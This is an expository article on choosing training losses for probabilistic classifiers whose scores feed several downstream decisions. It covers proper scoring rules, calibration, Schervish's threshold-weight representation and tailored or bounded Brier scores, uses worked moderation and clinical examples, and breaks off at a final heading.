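# Choosing a training objective for predictors that are reused in other decisions

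## What does a predicted probability promise to someone who decides with it?

A probabilistic classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that gives each case a number between 0 and 1. People read this number as the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting or an email being spam. Whoever trains a classifier usually has one use in mind, but other people then base their own decisions on its numbers without having had a say in the training.

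Two teams at an online platform might use the same classifier, which estimates the chance that a message is harmful. The blocking team removes messages automatically. A wrong removal brings an appeal and an angry customer, while a user will probably report a missed harmful message within the hour, so the team assigns a loss of 9 to a wrong removal and 1 to a miss. The review team decides which messages a human moderator reads. A needless review wastes a few minutes, but no one catches the harmful messages this team misses, so it assigns a loss of 1 to a needless review and 9 to a miss.

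### From a probability to a decision

Write p for the probability that a message is harmful, a for the cost of a false alarm and m for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on the message costs (1 − p)·a on average, because the action is a mistake only if the message is harmless. Leaving it alone costs p·m. Acting is therefore at least as cheap when (1 − p)·a ≤ p·m, which rearranges to

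p ≥ a / (a + m).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. For the blocking team it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and for the review team it is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A message with a probability of 0.4 should go to a moderator but not be blocked. The teams can agree about the facts and still treat every message with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 differently.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for the general case, in which correct decisions have costs too. The formula then uses the extra cost of each error over the correct decision for the same message. Reviewing a message takes a moderator's time whether or not the message is harmful, so the team's 9 has to mean the damage from a missed message minus the cost of the review that would have caught it. However many costs the formula includes, it gives a single threshold, and two users with the same threshold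 want the same decisions.

### Losses that are lowest at the true probability

The training data contain only outcomes, y = 1 for a harmful message and y = 0 for a harmless one, not the true probability p. Training adjusts the predictor until its average loss on these outcomes is low, where a loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction q was, given the outcome y. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when q = p, and it is strictly proper if no other q gives an expected loss as low. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the rule as a reward to maximise instead, and explain that it is appealing because a forecaster paid by it does best by reporting honestly.

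Two strictly proper rules dominate practice. The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)². Log loss is −log q when the message is harmful and −log(1 − q) when it is harmless. For the Brier score one line of algebra proves the point. If the message is harmful with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only at q = p, so the expected loss is lowest there. Some plausible losses, such as the absolute error |q − y|, lack this property. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above it. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) includes this calculation as an exercise. A predictor trained on absolute error would tend towards answers of 0 or 1, and neither team could apply its threshold.

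The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a predictor gives a harmful message a 0.01 probability of being harmful, its Brier score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and its log loss is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar-flare forecasts, and those from the Korean Space Weather Agency had an unremarkable mean Brier score of 0.184 but an infinite mean log loss.

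### Calibration and refinement

Suppose the classifier produces only three different scores, and the teams later learn which of 1,000 messages were harmful. The total is 200, so the base rate, the share of positive cases in the population, is 0.2.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

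A predictor is calibrated if, among cases given the same probability, the event occurs with that frequency. This predictor is calibrated in the bottom group, but its probabilities are too high in the other two. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group: 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.03.

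Most classifiers rarely give the same score twice, so analysts sort the scores into bins and compare the average score with the average outcome in each bin. This makes the ECE imprecise. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, note that errors of opposite sign within a bin can cancel. Even without bins, a tiny change in the scores can change the ECE a lot. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common cases, one always negative and the other always positive. A predictor that scores both at 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead scores the negative case at 0.499 and the positive case at 0.501, its predictions are slightly more accurate, but its ECE rises to 0.499.

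Refinement, the other part of predictive quality, is how well the scores separate cases with different true probabilities, regardless of the scores' exact values. Giving the three groups in the table the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would change calibration but not refinement.

A proper score includes both calibration and refinement. For the Brier score, the algebra above shows that in a group of messages with score s and observed frequency c, the average of (s − y)² is (s − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaged over the table, the first term, the calibration part, is 0.003 and the second, the refinement part, is 0.094. Their sum, 0.097, is the classifier's Brier score. Lower is better for both parts, and the refinement part reaches zero only if every group is wholly harmful or wholly harmless.

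Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trace the split to Sanders (1963), who derived it for the Brier score, and Bröcker (2009), who extended it to proper scoring rules in general. In the general form, the calibration part is a divergence between s and c, and the refinement part is the uncertainty that remains at c. For log loss, these are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy. Berta and colleagues also describe the refinement part as the loss that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the scores, and the calibration part as the loss that this relabelling would remove. Recalibration methods, covered in a later section, aim to remove the calibration part. The size of each part depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the two gaps of 0.10 in the table each add 0.01 per message, whereas under log loss the gap at 0.50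 adds about 0.02 and the gap at 0.95 adds about 0.07.

### Zero calibration error, almost no use

We can compare three predictors on the same 1,000 messages: the classifier as trained, the same classifier with its scores corrected to 0.05, 0.40 and 0.85, and a constant forecast that gives every message the base rate of 0.2. Each team trusts the scores and applies its threshold.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | Blocking team's cost | Review team's cost |
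|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.03 | 0.097 | 250 | 450 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.094 | 200 | 450 |
| Constant 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 | 200 | 800 |

The constant forecast has a perfect ECE, because 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 are harmful. But it is nearly useless, because every user has to treat all messages alike. The review team reads all 1,000, of which 800 are harmless. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, notes that for outcomes of any kind, the forecast that ignores all evidence is calibrated, and so is the true conditional probability. ECE alone is therefore little guide to a predictor's worth, but the Brier score differs between the two calibrated predictors.

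The blocking team trusts the score of 0.95 and blocks 100 messages, 15 of them harmless, for a loss of 135. It also misses another 115 harmful messages. It would have done better never to block, because the true frequency of 0.85 is below its threshold of 0.9. The score was off by only 0.10, but that put it on the wrong side of the threshold and made an informative predictor worse for this team than an uninformative one. The review team's threshold is far from both values, so its loss stayed at 450. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that calibrated predictions guarantee better decisions than miscalibrated ones with the same discriminative power, but the review team's unchanged loss suggests that "no worse" is the safer wording.

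### What the promise covers

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) sums up the benefit of deciding with a calibrated score as "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss users expect from the scores equals the average loss they incur. The blocking team's scores did not meet this condition, since the team expected 5 wrong blocks among 100 messages scored 0.95 and made 15. No regrets means that no other way of turning scores into actions would have led to a lower average loss. Among messages that share a calibrated score s, a fraction s is harmful, so using s in place of p in the threshold formula gives the action with the lowest average loss for that group. This holds for every group, whatever losses are assigned to the two kinds of error.

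Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse: if trusting the scores is optimal for every decision task, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated. For imperfectly calibrated predictors, they show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who takes the scores at face value loses at most twice the ECE compared with the best use of the same scores. This bound uses the exact population ECE, which is hard to estimate from a sample.

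The guarantee compares only decision rules that use the score and nothing else. Jessica Hullman, in a blog post on calibration and decision-making, calls the result close to tautological when stated this way, and observes that organisations keep human experts in the loop because they expect them to know something the model does not. A moderator who can see the sender's history may have such knowledge, so her best decision may well differ from the one based on the score alone. Calibration also does not determine a unique probability for a single message. Gopalan and Hu point out that two forecasters can both be calibrated when one puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the other at 30%, since each groups the days differently. A score can also be calibrated after discarding most of the information in the message, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) stresses that calibration checks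 alone cannot detect that loss.

### Four kinds of reuse

The guarantee also assumes that the messages come from one population, that "harmful" has one meaning, and that the user only chooses actions in response to the score. Reuse can violate these assumptions.

New costs are the mildest change. If a needless review becomes half as expensive, the review team lowers its threshold from 0.1 to about 0.05 and can keep using a calibrated score as it is. Often the costs are unknown at training time. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives the example of a retailer who decides how much to stock at a wholesale price that keeps changing after the forecaster has finished the model.

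A predicted probability may need correcting when the classifier is used on a new population. Suppose another platform adopts the classifier and only 2% of its messages are harmful. If harmful messages look the same on both platforms, and harmless ones do too, Elkan's theorem on changed base rates gives an exact correction, which multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. A probability of 0.85 on the first platform becomes 0.32 on the second. The formula doesn't apply if the messages themselves differ, for instance in slang or language.

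The meaning of the label may also change. A platform that bans insults, or one that bans only threats, needs the probability of a different event from the one in the training labels. The old score may still rank messages usefully, but changing the threshold cannot turn it into the probability the platform needs.

Finally, the score can be used as a training target for another model or as a rule for selecting among candidates. Selection alone can leave the score reliable. The highest-scoring of a hundred unrelated messages from the original population is still harmful as often as a calibrated score indicates. The score becomes unreliable when a person or a training process produces text in order to get a low score. Such text concentrates where the classifier's scores are too low, so the observed frequencies behind the score no longer apply to it.

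### Which loss to train with

The developer could fit the classifier to the blocking team's needs alone, using a task-specific loss, which weights errors by their consequences for a single decision. The loss would be 9 when a harmless message scores above 0.9, 1 when a harmful message scores below 0.9, and 0 otherwise. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, a loss of this form depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. A message with a true probability of 0.05 can therefore score 0.05 or 0.6 at the same expected loss. The difference doesn't matter to the blocking team, but it can change the review team's decisions, because their threshold lies in the range where scores are arbitrary.

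The alternative is a general-purpose scoring rule, meaning a strictly proper one chosen without a particular decision in mind. In practice, this is log loss or the Brier score. For several standard learning methods, Elkan similarly advised learning from the training set as it stands, estimating probabilities, and considering costs only when making the decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) adds that separating prediction from decision lets one predictor serve several tasks and remain usable when the loss changes. *Omnipredictors* (2021) formalizes this idea as the goal of a single predictor that later users can adapt to many losses without returning to the data. A predictor that gave the true probabilities would meet that goal perfectly.

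A learned predictor seldom matches the true probabilities, which is the argument for a task-specific loss. Training on a limited class of predictors selects the one closest to the true probabilities, and, as Gopalan and Hu note, the loss determines what counts as close. Distinguishing a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6 changes nothing for either team, but log loss and the Brier score both count the difference, so a small model may use its capacity there and be less accurate around 0.9. With unlimited data and a class that contained the true probabilities, minimizing any strictly proper loss would find them, and both teams could use the result. The choice of loss matters because data are limited and most models are misspecified, meaning that their class doesn't contain the true probabilities.

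## Is any scoring rule neutral between decisions?

Log loss and the Brier score give some later users of a predictor more weight than others, even though a developer can use either without naming a decision. Strictly proper rules differ in how they weight deviations from the true probability, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) note in *Every pooling rule has its world*, and each deviation harms some users and leaves others unaffected. Schervish's representation, a result from statistics, shows which users a rule counts and how heavily.

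### A scoring rule as an average over users

Dividing each user's two costs by their sum puts users with different costs on one scale. The blocking team's costs of 9 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss become 0.9 and 0.1, and the review team's become 0.1 and 0.9. A user's decision threshold c is a/(a + m), so the rescaled costs are c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. The sum, which is 10 for both teams, measures the stakes.

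Take one message with a prediction of q. If the message turns out to be harmful, the users who wrongly left it alone are those with thresholds above q, and each loses 1 − c. If it turns out to be harmless, the users who wrongly acted are those with thresholds below q, and each loses c. Let w(c) be a weight, zero or positive, for how much the users at threshold c count. The weighted total is then

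loss if harmful = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, for c from q to 1

loss if harmless = ∫ c w(c) dc, for c from 0 to q.

Every total of this kind is a proper scoring rule, because each user's expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability p. For a user with threshold c, the expected loss from acting minus that from not acting is (1 − p)c − p(1 − c) = c − p, so making the wrong choice adds |p − c| to the user's expected loss. Only users whose thresholds lie between p and q make the wrong choice. The excess loss from a wrong prediction is therefore the integral of |p − c| w(c) over the thresholds between p and q. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, this integral is positive whenever q differs from p, so the rule is strictly proper.

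The converse also holds, and the proof is short for smooth rules. Let L₁(q) be the loss when the message is harmful and L₀(q) the loss when it is harmless. A proper rule has its lowest expected loss at q = p, so the derivative of p·L₁(q) + (1 − p)·L₀(q) with respect to q must be zero at q = p. This means L₀′(p)/p equals −L₁′(p)/(1 − p). If we call this common value w(p), integrating gives the two formulas above. The weight cannot be negative, because then q = p would maximize the expected loss instead of minimizing it.

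*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) states the result for any proper rule that assigns zero loss to a perfect prediction, and credits it to Schervish (1989). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces the integral form back to Shuford and colleagues (1966). In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) treat the losses at single thresholds as the building blocks of all the others, and find the weight function a more intuitive description of a scoring rule than its usual formula.

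### The weights behind the two standard rules

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score:

∫ 2(1 − c) dc, for c from q to 1, is (1 − q)²

∫ 2c dc, for c from 0 to q, is q².

(Some authors use a weight of 1 and get half the Brier score, which ranks predictors in the same order.) With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), one factor cancels in each integral and the result is log loss:

∫ (1/c) dc, for c from q to 1, is −log q

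∫ (1/(1 − c)) dc, for c from 0 to q, is −log(1 − q).

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) describes a bet for which the Brier score exactly measures a forecaster's average loss. A ticket pays $2 if some event happens, and its price is drawn uniformly between $0 and $2. A forecaster who gives the event probability q buys the ticket whenever the price is below 2q. Compared with someone who knows the outcome, she loses on average (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and q² dollars if it does not.

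Few users face anything like this lottery. Under a constant weight, half the total weight falls on thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other. Only 2% falls on thresholds below 0.01 or above 0.99, where one error is more than 99 times as bad as the other.

Log loss has a weight of 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001. It spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, so thresholds with odds between 1:1,000 and 1:100 count as much as those with odds between 1:1 and 10:1. The weights add up to infinity, so no collection of yes-or-no decisions with finite average stakes matches log loss exactly. Log loss does fit a bettor described by Tammet and colleagues who, at even odds, puts a fraction q of her wealth on the event and the rest against it. With q = 0.8, a fortune of 100 becomes 160 if the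 event happens and 40 if it does not. The logarithm of the factor by which her wealth changes is, up to a constant, the negative of log loss. A bettor who puts everything on the wrong side loses all her money, which corresponds to an infinite loss.

The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over decision thresholds, and log loss spreads it evenly over the log-odds of those thresholds, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer either scale. In Levinstein's account, the weight at a threshold is the probability density of facing a decision there multiplied by the expected stakes of that decision. Choosing a "neutral" rule therefore amounts to forecasting which decisions users will face and how much will depend on them.

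### Two predictors ranked in opposite orders

Suppose half of all messages have a true probability of 0.01 of being harmful, and the other half have a true probability of 0.5. Predictor A's estimates are far too low for the first group and correct for the second. Predictor B's estimates are correct for the first group and somewhat too high for the second.

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
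| Score where the truth is 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Score where the truth is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Excess log loss | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Thresholds at which it misleads | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The excess is a predictor's loss minus the loss of the true probabilities, averaged over both groups. A's excess is about a hundredth of B's under the Brier score, but B has the smaller excess under log loss.

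A team that screens for credible threats might consider a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.001. It should examine every message in the first group. If it relies on A's score of 0.0001, it examines none of them, and its average loss is 0.01 × 999 = 9.99 per message instead of 0.99. B leads this team to the right decision in both groups. A team that assigns a loss of 11 to a false alarm and 9 to a miss has a threshold of 0.55. It should leave the second group alone, for an average loss of 4.5 per message, but B's score of 0.6 leads it to act, for an average loss of 5.5. A is the better choice for this team. A team with a threshold of 0.3 makes the same decisions with either predictor.

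When we scale each team's costs to add up to 1, the first team's mistake costs an extra 0.009 per message and the second team's an extra 0.05. B's mistake is larger and affects a wider range of thresholds, so B has the worse Brier score. Log loss ranks B better because it gives a threshold of 0.001 about 250 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.55.

The rules can also differ on which of two calibrated sources is better, not just on which calibration error is worse. In an example from Levinstein, Alice thinks that her baseball team has an even chance of winning tonight. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the final result and otherwise gives no information. Looking up the pitcher gives the lower expected Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.2, but the other source gives the lower expected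 log loss, about 0.55 against 0.56. The rankings differ because the sources are useful at different thresholds. If Alice's threshold is below 0.25 or above 0.75, the pitcher's name cannot change her decision, whereas a revealed result can help at any threshold. The pitcher's name is more useful to people with thresholds between about 0.31 and 0.69, and the chance of a revealed result is more useful to everyone else.

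Sometimes every strictly proper rule ranks two predictors the same way. Levinstein compares two trusted experts, one who will report either 0.8 or 0.2 and another who will report either 0.6 or 0.4. The first is the better source under every such rule. When one predictor does at least as well as another at every threshold, no weighting of the thresholds can give the other a better score.

### Should the rule depend on the decisions ahead?

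Levinstein's argument starts with an agent who wants good outcomes and has a credence, or degree of belief, about rain. She doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on it, though they might involve an umbrella, a picnic or a bet. She can still evaluate her credence by averaging the losses it might cause over the decisions she expects. By Schervish's theorem, this average is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if she thinks a decision at any threshold is possible. The right rule is therefore the one whose weights match her expectations, and it can differ from one proposition to the next.

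In his examples, the standard rules fit ordinary decisions poorly. A credence of 0.01 that one's house will burn down this year calls for a different insurance policy from a credence of 0.0001, so low thresholds deserve heavy weight, much as log loss gives them. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million won't change what the owner does, and log loss gives thresholds in that range even more weight. For rain, his decisions depend on credences near 0.5, and he doubts that any will depend on which side of 0.05 or 0.95 his credence falls. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, gives the most weight to thresholds near 0.5, so it suits the rain case better than the Brier score or log loss.

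The argument assumes that neither the agent's credence nor her action affects whether the event happens. This is more likely to hold for a belief about the weather than for a score that people try to evade.

Accuracy-first epistemologists hold that the proper measure of a credence doesn't depend on its practical uses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains, they consider accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, the only fundamental epistemic value. Several philosophers have tried to derive the measure from what accuracy is. Leitgeb and Pettigrew, for instance, defend the Brier score on the grounds that it avoids a certain kind of rational dilemma. Others allow the measure to vary with a person's epistemic values.

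Levinstein objects that closeness to the truth doesn't obviously favour proper rules. Absolute error is a natural measure of distance, but it can favour absurd credences over sensible ones. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with credence 0 in each colour has a total absolute error of 1, whichever ball comes out, while a person with credence 1/3 in each has a total error of 4/3. A pragmatist can reject this measure because credences that score well on it would lead to bad decisions, but an accuracy-first philosopher needs some other reason.

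James Joyce has offered an argument for strict propriety that doesn't mention decisions. He argues that for any coherent set of credences, some body of evidence makes exactly those credences the rational response. Under a measure that is not strictly proper, a person with that evidence could regard some other credences as at least as good as her own and switch to them without fault, which contradicts the claim that hers were uniquely rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a criticism by Alan Hájek and a defence by Richard Pettigrew, and the matter remains open.

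Even if the accuracy-first programme succeeded completely, it would not change whether predictor A or B is better for a given user. If the Brier score were the one true measure of accuracy, it would still equal the average loss under a constant weight on thresholds, and the team with a threshold of 0.001 would still do worse with predictor A, even though A would be the more accurate predictor. The dispute is about why a scoring rule matters, and settling it would not change the weights, which anyone choosing a predictor for practical use still has to consider.

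### How much rankings vary in practice

Researchers long assumed that the choice between strictly proper scoring rules made little difference. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers quote a 1970 claim that different rules rank forecasters in essentially the same order. They tested this claim using forecasts from a website where members of the public predicted world events, such as changes of leadership and new conflicts.

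Ten of these forecasters all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions. Their rankings under the Brier score and log loss had a rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster came third under the Brier score and last under log loss, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some were wrong. Under a third strictly proper rule, which concentrates its weight on high thresholds, the forecaster who had come sixth under the Brier score came first.

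The sample is tiny, and the authors say that correlations might change less in a larger group. A second analysis covered 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions, comparing each with the crowd's average forecast. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), a typical "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a strictly proper rule that emphasises low thresholds, it beat only 333 (53%). The average forecast predicted stability well but gave low probabilities to some upheavals that then occurred, and such misses score very badly under this rule.

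In this larger comparison, log loss and the Brier score gave nearly the same answer. Both treat high and low thresholds symmetrically, and the average beat just over 80% of individuals under every rule that did so. The conclusions changed when the rule gave more weight to thresholds on one side. Merkle and Steyvers therefore advise deciding first how much worse one error is than the other, and then how tightly to concentrate the weight around the threshold this implies. They found that the second choice made little difference for thresholds between about 0.2 and 0.8, but could matter a good deal at the extremes.

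They also point out that a strictly proper rule gives forecasters an incentive to report honestly but constrains the person who chooses the rule much less. An analyst who wanted to show that crowds are wise could have found a strictly proper rule that supported the claim in these data, and so could an analyst who wanted to show the opposite.

### What most evaluations assume instead

Many published evaluations of classifiers use neither kind of proper scoring rule. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation should model the consequences of the decisions a classifier will inform. They ask whether users can decide each case separately or must fill a fixed quota, and whether the evaluator knows the decision threshold in advance. When decisions are separate and the threshold is uncertain, which they consider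 the usual situation, they recommend averaging the loss over thresholds with the Brier score or log loss.

Common metrics also weight thresholds. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications at a threshold of 0.5, puts all its weight on that threshold and so treats both errors as equally serious. In one paper's example of prostate cancer screening, this amounts to treating erectile dysfunction from unnecessary treatment as half as bad as death. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. David Hand showed that, for a calibrated model, it reflects an average of losses over thresholds distributed like the model's own scores. The AUC can therefore evaluate two models under different mixtures of hypothetical users, neither based on anyone's actual costs. Flores and colleagues consider the AUC more suitable when decisions depend on one another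 because of a quota, such as the number of intensive-care beds, and the size of the quota varies.

One survey used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the metrics reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning, FAccT, on fairness and accountability, and CHIL, on health. More than half of the papers on binary classification at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy. The AUC was the most common metric at CHIL. The Brier score and log loss were both rare, each below 15%. In training, however, developers routinely minimise log loss and then select the final model by some other metric.

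The survey shows which metrics are popular, but not that they are wrong for each paper. That depends on the survey's premise about typical deployments, and a paper that introduces a new learning method may not be written for any particular deployment. The recommendation to average over thresholds assumes that the base rate stays the same between testing and use, and that users treat the score as a probability and apply their best threshold to it. The paper making this recommendation adds that the interpretation works cleanly only if acting costs the same whether or not the case is positive, and if the cost of a missed case does not vary between the scenarios in the average.

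### Between one threshold and all of them

In 2017 Assel and colleagues objected that the Brier score, which averages over every threshold, gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. A doctor deciding on a biopsy might use a risk threshold of 5%, 10% or 20%, but is unlikely to use 90%. Decision curve analysis, the usual alternative in medicine, plots a model's net benefit at each threshold separately, so it gives no overall ranking when the curves of two models cross.

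Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible interval of thresholds. Their bounded-threshold Brier score gives constant weight to thresholds between two limits, a and b, and none to those outside. The calculation raises every score below a to a, lowers every score above b to b, and takes the Brier score of the results. It then does the same to the outcomes, turning each 0 into a and each 1 into b, and subtracts their Brier score. Up to a constant factor, the difference is the average loss over thresholds from a to b. The same procedure with log loss spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the interval. Predictor B has no excess loss when the interval is 0.0005 to 0.05, and predictor A has none when it is 0.2 to 0.8.

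One test of the method used models that estimate breast cancer risk. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines variously set the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The test compared two logistic regression models and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One XGBoost version was trained with an internal threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds it was the worst model, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a bounded score of 0.000545 against 0.000662. Small changes to these limits didn't affect the ranking, but when the range was wide enough, the model's large losses at higher thresholds put it last again. This is a single case study, but it shows that the range of thresholds can determine which model a hospital should choose.

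The weighted Brier score of Zhu and colleagues replaces the interval with a smooth curve, a probability density over thresholds. The density is often from the Beta family, whose two parameters set where the curve peaks and how narrow it is. Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) both peak at a threshold of 1/8, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The narrower Beta(3, 15) suits a population in which patients have similar views on how to weigh the two errors. Beta(2, 8) suits a population with more varied views, or an evaluator who is unsure how to weigh the errors. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, which young patients might accept at a 10% risk of progression and older ones only at 20%. A predicted risk of 15% then calls for different decisions, and a score based on a single threshold would be wrong for one of the groups.

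These weights apply to thresholds, and applying them to outcomes instead would make the scoring rule improper. For example, if we double the squared error on harmful messages, a message with a true probability of 0.4 of being harmful has its lowest expected loss at a score of about 0.57.

In their clinical paper, Flores and colleagues argue that people can name an upper and a lower limit for the threshold more easily than the parameters of a Beta curve. They also note that a model used over a range of thresholds may need to be calibrated only within that range. But the bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. With limits of 0.05 and 0.2, for example, it gives predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 the same score.

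A Beta weight is positive at every threshold, so the weighted Brier score is a tailored scoring rule that remains strictly proper. In practice, this can still leave other users unprotected. Merkle and Steyvers call some rules "practically non-strict" because widely different forecasts get almost equal scores. Only about 2% of the weight of Beta(2, 8) lies above a threshold of 0.5, and only about 0.1% of the weight of Beta(3, 15) does. The review team, with its threshold of 0.1, could reasonably use either weight to choose a classifier. At the blocking team's threshold of 0.9, the density of Beta(2, 8) is less than 0.00001, so even large errors there would barely affect a classifier's score.

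## When does training for one known decision do better?

A loss built for one decision can help only when the model is misspecified or data are limited, because otherwise training with any strictly proper scoring rule recovers the true probabilities. A misspecified model often does better when trained for the decision at hand, but log loss tends to do better when data are limited and the model is nearly right.

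### How a limited model spends its accuracy

Suppose a platform receives three kinds of message. Of every 1,000 messages, 400 have a 0.05 probability of being harmful, 400 have a probability of 0.6, and 200 have a probability of 0.95. The only available model can divide messages into two groups and score each group by its observed frequency of harmful messages. Split A separates the safest kind from the other two, and Split B separates the most dangerous kind from the other two.

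| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.05 and 0.72 | 0.325 and 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.141 | 0.185 |
| Log loss | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Blocking team's cost per 1,000 messages | 450 | 350 |
| Review team's cost per 1,000 messages | 350 | 550 |

Both predictors are calibrated, so they differ only in refinement. Split A does better on both log loss and the Brier score. But its highest score is 0.72, below the blocking team's threshold of 0.9, so the team never blocks anything. With Split B, the team blocks 200 messages, 10 of them harmless, and saves 100 units of cost.

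Split A is better for every user with a threshold between 0.05 and 0.6, and Split B is better for every user with a threshold between 0.6 and 0.95. Below 0.05 and above 0.95, both splits lead to the same decisions. Split B would therefore score better under a strictly proper rule that puts enough of its weight between 0.6 and 0.95. If the model could form three groups, it would give every message its true probability, which would get the best expected score under every strictly proper rule.

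### Deriving the weight from the downstream task

The weight in a tailored scoring rule can come from a judgement about which thresholds matter, but *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the calculation that will use the probabilities. Its example is inverse probability weighting, a method for estimating the average effect of a treatment when people weren't assigned to it at random.

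The method needs each person's propensity score, which is the probability that someone with their characteristics receives the treatment. It divides the outcome of each treated person by this probability, and the outcome of each untreated person by one minus it. A treated person with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 people. If the model estimates the propensity as 0.001 instead, the same person counts as 1,000 and can dominate the estimate. An error of the same size near 0.5 only changes the weight from 2 to about 2.04.

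The derivation begins with a bound on the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect. Write p for the true propensity and q for the model's estimate. The error is at most a constant plus a multiple of the average of two terms, one for bias and one for variance:

bias term = (p/q − 1)² + ((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1)²

variance term = p(1/q − 1/p)² + (1 − p)(1/(1 − q) − 1/(1 − p))²

Both terms are zero when q = p, and for small errors they grow with the square of q − p. Their second derivative at q = p measures how sensitive the treatment estimate is to errors at that probability. Added together, the two second derivatives are

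w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

Plaud and colleagues use this sensitivity as the weight function of the scoring rule. It is about 42,000 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5, whereas the weight function of log loss is only about 25 times as large. Integrating the weight gives the loss for a treated person,

1/q² − 2/(1 − q) + 2 log(q(1 − q)),

and exchanging q and 1 − q gives the loss for an untreated one. The resulting rule is strictly proper.

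The last step is to choose an output function that matches the tailored loss. A classifier computes an unrestricted number z, then converts it to a probability, usually with the sigmoid function. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to z is q − y, the prediction minus the outcome. With the tailored loss and a sigmoid, the gradient grows like 1/q² as q approaches zero. In one test, its size reached 10²⁴ within a few training steps. Replacing the sigmoid with a function whose inverse has derivative w brings the gradient back to q − y. In the same test, the gradient then stayed below 0.28.

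The matching function approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly than the sigmoid. At z = 10, the sigmoid gives 0.99995 and the matching function gives about 0.7. Computing it requires solving a fourth-degree equation for each prediction, which added about 2% to the training time of a neural network but made XGBoost five times slower.

Plaud and colleagues acknowledge that the loss matches the bound only for small errors and that they have no guarantee for predictions far from the truth.

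### How the tailored rule performed

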